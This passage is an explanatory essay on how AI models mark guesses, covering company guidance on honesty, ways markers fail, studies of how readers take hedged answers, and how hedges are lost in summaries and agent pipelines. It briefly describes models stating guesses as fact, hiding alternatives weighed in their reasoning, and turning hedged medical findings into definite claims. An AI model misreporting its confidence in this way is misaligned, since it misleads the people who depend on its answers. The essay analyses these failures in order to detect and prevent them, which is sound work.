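Anthropic also condemns what it calls epistemic cowardice, which is giving deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or placate people. A model that favours 1921 but says "some time in the 1920s" to avoid being proved wrong is doing something similar, though the date isn't controversial. Developers therefore shouldn't treat vagueness as a safe alternative to a marked guess.

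OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document is now organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That would count against both stating a guess as fact and presenting a known fact as a guess.

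OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, and the German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer. It seems reasonable to let users' preferences decide the form of a marker too, so that a model gives percentages to a user who likes them and says "my best guess" to one who finds them irritating. Whether the model reveals its uncertainty at all is a matter of honesty, not style. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds the new one similar in philosophy and practice, so the example of the dizzy user is probably still a fair guide.

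These documents describe what the companies want, and both companies admit that their models may fall short. OpenAI tested its models' compliance with the Spec and found overall rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Newer models have since replaced all three. The tests cover everything from safety to tone, so a model could score 87% and still be bad at marking its guesses.

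### How markers fail and how to notice

A guess stated flatly is the hardest failure to spot from a single answer, because a flat "1921" looks the same whether or not it is a guess. The simplest sign is that the answer changes. If the historian asks again in a fresh conversation and gets an equally flat "1922", at least one of the two was a bad assertion. Getting "1921" every time doesn't rule out a guess, since some models always give their top answer or repeat the same mistake. If the developer can see the model's reasoning, a second sign is that the reasoning weighs 1921 against 1922 but the reply mentions only 1921. Anthropic's constitution forbids this kind of mismatch between finished reasoning and the reply.

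When a model marks facts it knows as guesses, the harm is less obvious because the answers are still correct. But a reader who keeps checking answers like "My best guess is that the First World War ended in 1918" and finding them right will stop checking, and will then also accept "My best guess is 1921" when the model really is guessing. A developer can detect the problem by testing the model on questions with known answers and counting how many of the answers it marks as guesses are right. If 95% are, the model is marking things it knows. In a single conversation, the sign is that the model can immediately cite good evidence for its supposed guess.

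A model that marks every answer as a guess does so even when the question leaves no room for doubt. To test for this, the developer can mix questions like "What is seven times eight?" with questions about obscure treaties and compare how often the marker appears. If the rates are about the same, the marker is a habit. The habit may be limited to one subject, so the developer can also compare rates by topic. The post *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes a passage headed "Excessive uncertainty about experiences" from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which often hedged explicitly when asked about its own experiences. As the post's title suggests, such hedges could reflect real doubt or just training. Counting them can't settle which, because nobody knows the correct answers to questions about a model's experiences.

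The last failure occurs in longer answers. Suppose the model writes, "My best guess is 1921. The treaty therefore came before the conference of early 1922, and the delegates there would have known its terms." The second sentence depends on the first but isn't marked as a guess. According to the encyclopedia, if someone asserts two claims that together imply a third, others may ask how she knows the third. If she only conjectures the two claims, she is committed to the third only as a conjecture. A conclusion that depends on a guess should likewise count only as a guess, even if its other premises are certain.

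A model can find the sentences that depend on a guess by replacing the guess with the next most likely answer and rereading what follows. Suppose it guessed that a treaty dates from 1921. If the treaty dates from late 1922 instead, it didn't come before the conference, and the delegates couldn't have known its final terms. Every sentence that the change would make false or doubtful needs its own marker. Repeating "I guess" each time would be tedious, so the model can instead write "If it was 1921, the treaty came before the conference". It can assert this outright because it is true whichever year is right.

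Some later sentences need a marker of lower confidence than the first. If the model begins with "My best guess is 1921" and goes on to describe the signing ceremony in Geneva that year, the reader should be less confident in the description of the ceremony than in the year.

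## Checking that people and programs take the answer as a guess

A marker works only if whoever receives the answer treats it as a guess. Philosophers use "uptake" to mean a listener's recognition of which speech act a speaker has performed. Suppose the model replies "My best guess is 1921" and the historian enters 1921 in her catalogue as an established date. Either she didn't realise it was a guess, which is a failure of uptake, or she realised and used it anyway. The first problem calls for a clearer marker and the second for some other safeguard. Most experiments can't distinguish these problems because they measure what readers believe or do, not what readers think the system claimed.

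### What readers infer from a hedged answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all old models now. Participants saw each answer with an explanation, but not the probability the model assigned to it.

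People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time, while readers' confidence was higher for it only 59 to 60% of the time. Chance would be 50%.

The researchers then had the models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and readers' confidence rose and fell accordingly. But longer explanations also made readers more confident, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for the most informative guess markers, since a sentence about what a guess is based on could make the guess more convincing than it should be.

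Steyvers and colleagues also looked at only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' judgements were more accurate in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were not. Similarly, a historian who knows that "1921" is a guess may still not know the right year. Across the multiple-choice experiments, readers gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they gave a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

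People who can look things up may do better. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For some of these participants, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but I would guess", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

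| What participants saw | Gave the system's answer | Were right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the system and improved their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. When the system was wrong and hedged in the first person, participants were still less accurate (52.0%) than people who answered the same questions without AI answers (64.7%).

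These averages don't show whether readers treated hedged answers differently from unhedged ones. Among readers who saw impersonal hedges, agreement was 84.7% for unhedged answers and 70.9% for hedged ones. Among those who saw first-person hedges, the difference was smaller (79.5% against 73.4%) and not statistically significant. The first-person hedges may have made people warier of everything the system told them, and they did make people less willing to use it. A guess marker should make readers more careful about the guesses in particular. On that measure, the impersonal hedges look at least as good as the first-person ones, although the difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

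Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring whether people take an answer as a guess when they asked participants why the system had expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 participants who had seen hedges, 102 thought the system had trouble answering the particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. But the researchers didn't ask what the system had claimed to know. They also pooled "I would guess" with phrases such as "it seems to me", so their results can't show the effect of the word "guess" on its own.

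*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 88% of answers that began "I'm sure it's", 16% of those that began "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess it's" and 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. The "guess" phrase also mentioned uncertainty, and either part could have made people less likely to rely on the answer.

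People relied on answers that began "I would answer it's" 68% of the time, as often as on those that began "I'm fairly sure it's". When a model has to name one year, "I would answer 1921" might indicate only its pick, but many readers would apparently take it as a fairly confident claim. They could well read "I'd say 1921" the same way.

Some ways of showing uncertainty have backfired. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words), on the relations stated in an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more. Marking relations made them click fewer links and run fewer searches, perhaps because they felt the system had done the checking for them. If a model highlighted only "1921" in a paragraph about the treaty, the historian might assume the rest was correct.

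Explaining the uncertainty may not help much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Their confidence was about the same whether they saw an explanation of the uncertainty, an explanation of the verdict or no explanation.

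### When the guess turns out to be wrong

People often say "I'm guessing" so that nobody will blame them if they are wrong. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, tested a similar case with two witnesses to a car accident. Both identified the same man as a passenger, but only one was confident. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 after reading the statements, after learning whether the identification was right, and after learning what it was based on. Both witnesses were wrong in one experiment (108 participants) and right in the other (109 participants).

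| What participants had learned | Confident witness | Unsure witness |
|---|---|---|
| **Both wrong:** statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| The identification was wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 |
| The man had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 |
| **Both right:** statements only | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| The identification was right | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| Neither witness could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 |

The unsure witness's rating hardly changed in either experiment. The confident witness lost credibility by being wrong and regained most of it when the mistake turned out to be reasonable. He also lost credibility when it turned out he had been right by luck. If people judge models the same way, a model that flatly answers "1921" at a credence of 0.40 will gain undeserved trust whenever it is right, until someone finds out how little evidence it had.

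*We might be wrong* (Collins and Hahn, 2019) reports six experiments in which hedging protected speakers much less. The speakers made unlikely claims. In one example, a nurse recommended valium for a severe cough. Some speakers stated the claim flatly, while others began with "I suspect that" or "I might be wrong, but I think". In the last experiment, 204 participants learned that the claims were false, then rated the speakers' reliability from 0 to 100. The average was 25 for flat claims, 22 for "I suspect that" and 30 for "I might be wrong, but I think", compared with 77 for speakers who had made no claim. There was no clear evidence that hedging helped. Participants in two of the earlier experiments had rated the hedged claims as much weaker than the flat ones, so they had probably noticed the hedges.

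The claims may explain much of the difference. A nurse who even suspects that valium is a good cough remedy seems badly informed, whereas anyone might mistake a man for his twin. Collins and Hahn also defined reliability partly as whether someone tends to say the truth, and a wrong guess counts against that however modestly it is worded. So calling an answer a guess probably protects a speaker more when the guess was sensible. This seems fair, since a wrong "1921" would have been a better guess than a wrong "1924".

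Blame is separate from reliability. Mahr and Csibra (2021), in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, asked people how responsible a speaker would be if a statement proved false. The statements came with remarks such as "I saw it" or "Somebody told me". How strongly participants believed a statement predicted how responsible they held the speaker. This fits the theory in Vullioud, Clément and colleagues' *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that confident speakers give listeners a reason to believe them by accepting consequences if they are wrong. A guesser avoids some of those consequences but gives listeners less reason to believe the guess.

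All of these speakers were human. Kim and colleagues used an AI speaker, but they measured trust without first telling participants which answers were wrong. The experiments with witnesses and nurses measured credibility or reliability, not whether participants thought the speaker had lied. These studies therefore don't show whether people would accuse a model of lying if its guess proved false, or whether the words "my best guess" would make a difference.

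### How a marker gets lost

Readers can't treat an answer as a guess if the words marking it as one never reach them. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether models preserve phrases such as "possible pneumonia" when they rewrite medical records. They collected 1,200 documents containing 9,184 phrases, each expressing one of five levels of certainty. Three models from 2025 then summarised the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them in plain language for patients.

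Even when the models still mentioned a condition, they kept the original level of certainty only 34–46% of the time. They turned the phrase into a definite statement in 38–45% of cases and added doubt in about 1–2%. Telling them to preserve hedges raised the share they kept to 56–63% in the summaries and 43–48% in the versions for patients. About a third of the phrases were plain denials, such as "no evidence of", rather than hedges. The program that extracted the phrases also made some mistakes, but the models' changes were overwhelmingly towards certainty.

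The models apparently dropped many hedges that they could recognise. When Du and colleagues asked the best of the three directly, it identified the level of certainty correctly 78% of the time.

The more times a guess is rewritten, the more likely it is to lose its marker. Suppose each rewrite has a 63% chance of keeping the marker, which is about the best result in the study, and that a lost marker never returns. The marker's chance of surviving is then 0.63² ≈ 0.40 after two rewrites and 0.25 after three.

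*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges but affected formal ones less. A summary may therefore be more likely to drop the hedge from "I guess it was 1921" than from "The date is unconfirmed, possibly 1921".

Summaries can also distort the reason for a guess. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) describes how a summary can turn a limited claim into a general one. If the model guessed 1921 because the two states signed most of their treaties in the early 1920s, a summary might drop "most of" and make the guess look like a deduction.

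Programs can lose the marker without rewriting anything. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that when one AI component hands its work to another, it usually passes on only its choice, such as a search query or a completed field. A choice between two nearly equal options then looks the same as a confident one. They call this confidence laundering, because an uncertain decision ends up looking like valid data. The table shows what happens to the treaty date in such a chain.

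| Step | What it passes on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reply | "My best guess is 1921, at 40%. Next is 1922, at 30%." | Only the less likely years |
| Catalogue record | year: 1921; year confidence: 0.40 | The runner-up and the word "guess" |
| Spreadsheet | 1921; Geneva; 0.40 | Whether 0.40 applies to the year or the place |
| Another model's summary | "The states signed the treaty in Geneva in 1921." | Any sign of doubt |
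| A colleague's email | "The AI says it was 1921." | Any sign that the AI was guessing |

The spreadsheet illustrates what *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) calls structural flattening, in which an uncertainty value is kept but loses its connection to what it described. The colleague's email doesn't misquote the AI, because people ordinarily use "said" to report guesses as well as assertions. But readers will probably think the AI was vouching for the date. Writing "The AI guessed 1921 when I asked for one year" would avoid this.

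*LProp* (2026) notes that a bare confidence score omits the alternatives a later step needs if it has to revise the answer. The catalogue record has this problem even though its confidence score is correct. If the 1921 box is empty, a program that received only this record won't have 1922 as an alternative to try. However, passing on every alternative gives each later step more text to process.

Shi and colleagues found that attaching an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in the next component for every model they tested. They also suggest passing on part of the first model's internal state, which may contain more information than a score. People can't read such a signal, so it wouldn't help the historian. A simpler precaution for a catalogue is to store "1921?" instead of "1921", because the question mark stays with the date when someone copies it. A field that accepts only four digits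 will reject the entry, but someone will then at least have to decide what to do about it.

### A test for uptake

An evaluator can test a marker by showing two groups of readers the same answers to questions whose correct answers are known. The answers should include both guesses and well-supported facts. One group should see markers only on the guesses, and the other should see none, since hedges may change how readers treat a system's other answers.

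After each answer, the evaluator asks readers what the system claimed. The options could be that it knows the date is 1921, that it thinks 1921 is more likely than not, that it picked 1921 without claiming to know, or that the reader can't tell. Readers should also estimate the probability that the answer is right. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) notes that studies of how AI responses are worded typically record only whether people accept or reject a suggestion, which misses smaller changes in belief.

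The evaluator then asks what readers would do next, such as enter the date, look it up or start with the 1921 box. Better still, the evaluator gives them a catalogue and a link to the treaty series and records what they do. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants said in 64 to 72% of responses that they had drawn on the linked sources, but they had clicked a link in only 31 to 35% of cases. Records of real conversations can't replace the test because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users say next but little about what they believe or later decide.

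The next table gives invented results for a guess of "1921". Each cell shows the share among readers of the unmarked answer, then the share among readers of the marked one.

| Thought the system claimed to know | Entered the date without checking | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% → 20% | 60% → 15% | The marker worked |
| 70% → 20% | 60% → 55% | Readers understood the marker but ignored it |
| 70% → 65% | 60% → 20% | Readers became more careful without recognising a guess |
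| 70% → 65% | 60% → 55% | The marker failed |

If readers understand the marker but ignore it, rewording it probably won't help. The developer could instead stop the catalogue from accepting a guessed date until someone confirms it. If readers become careful without recognising which answers are guesses, they may distrust the system as a whole. The evaluator can check whether readers who saw markers elsewhere also stop accepting well-supported answers, such as an unmarked "1918" for the end of the First World War. If they do, the marker has done some harm.

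With 200 readers in each group, a drop from 70% to 65% is compatible with anything from a true drop of about 14 points to a rise of about 4. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand how large a drop would make the marker worth using. If that is 30 points, this result shows that the marker failed. With only 20 readers per group, the same percentages would not show whether it worked or failed.

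The evaluator should repeat the test with the text readers finally see, such as the catalogue entry or the summary, because a marker that works in the chat window may not be carried over. To test a program, the evaluator can change only "status: guess" to "status: confirmed" and compare what the program does. If it enters the date, calculates the deadline or writes the same unhedged sentence in both cases, the marker has failed.
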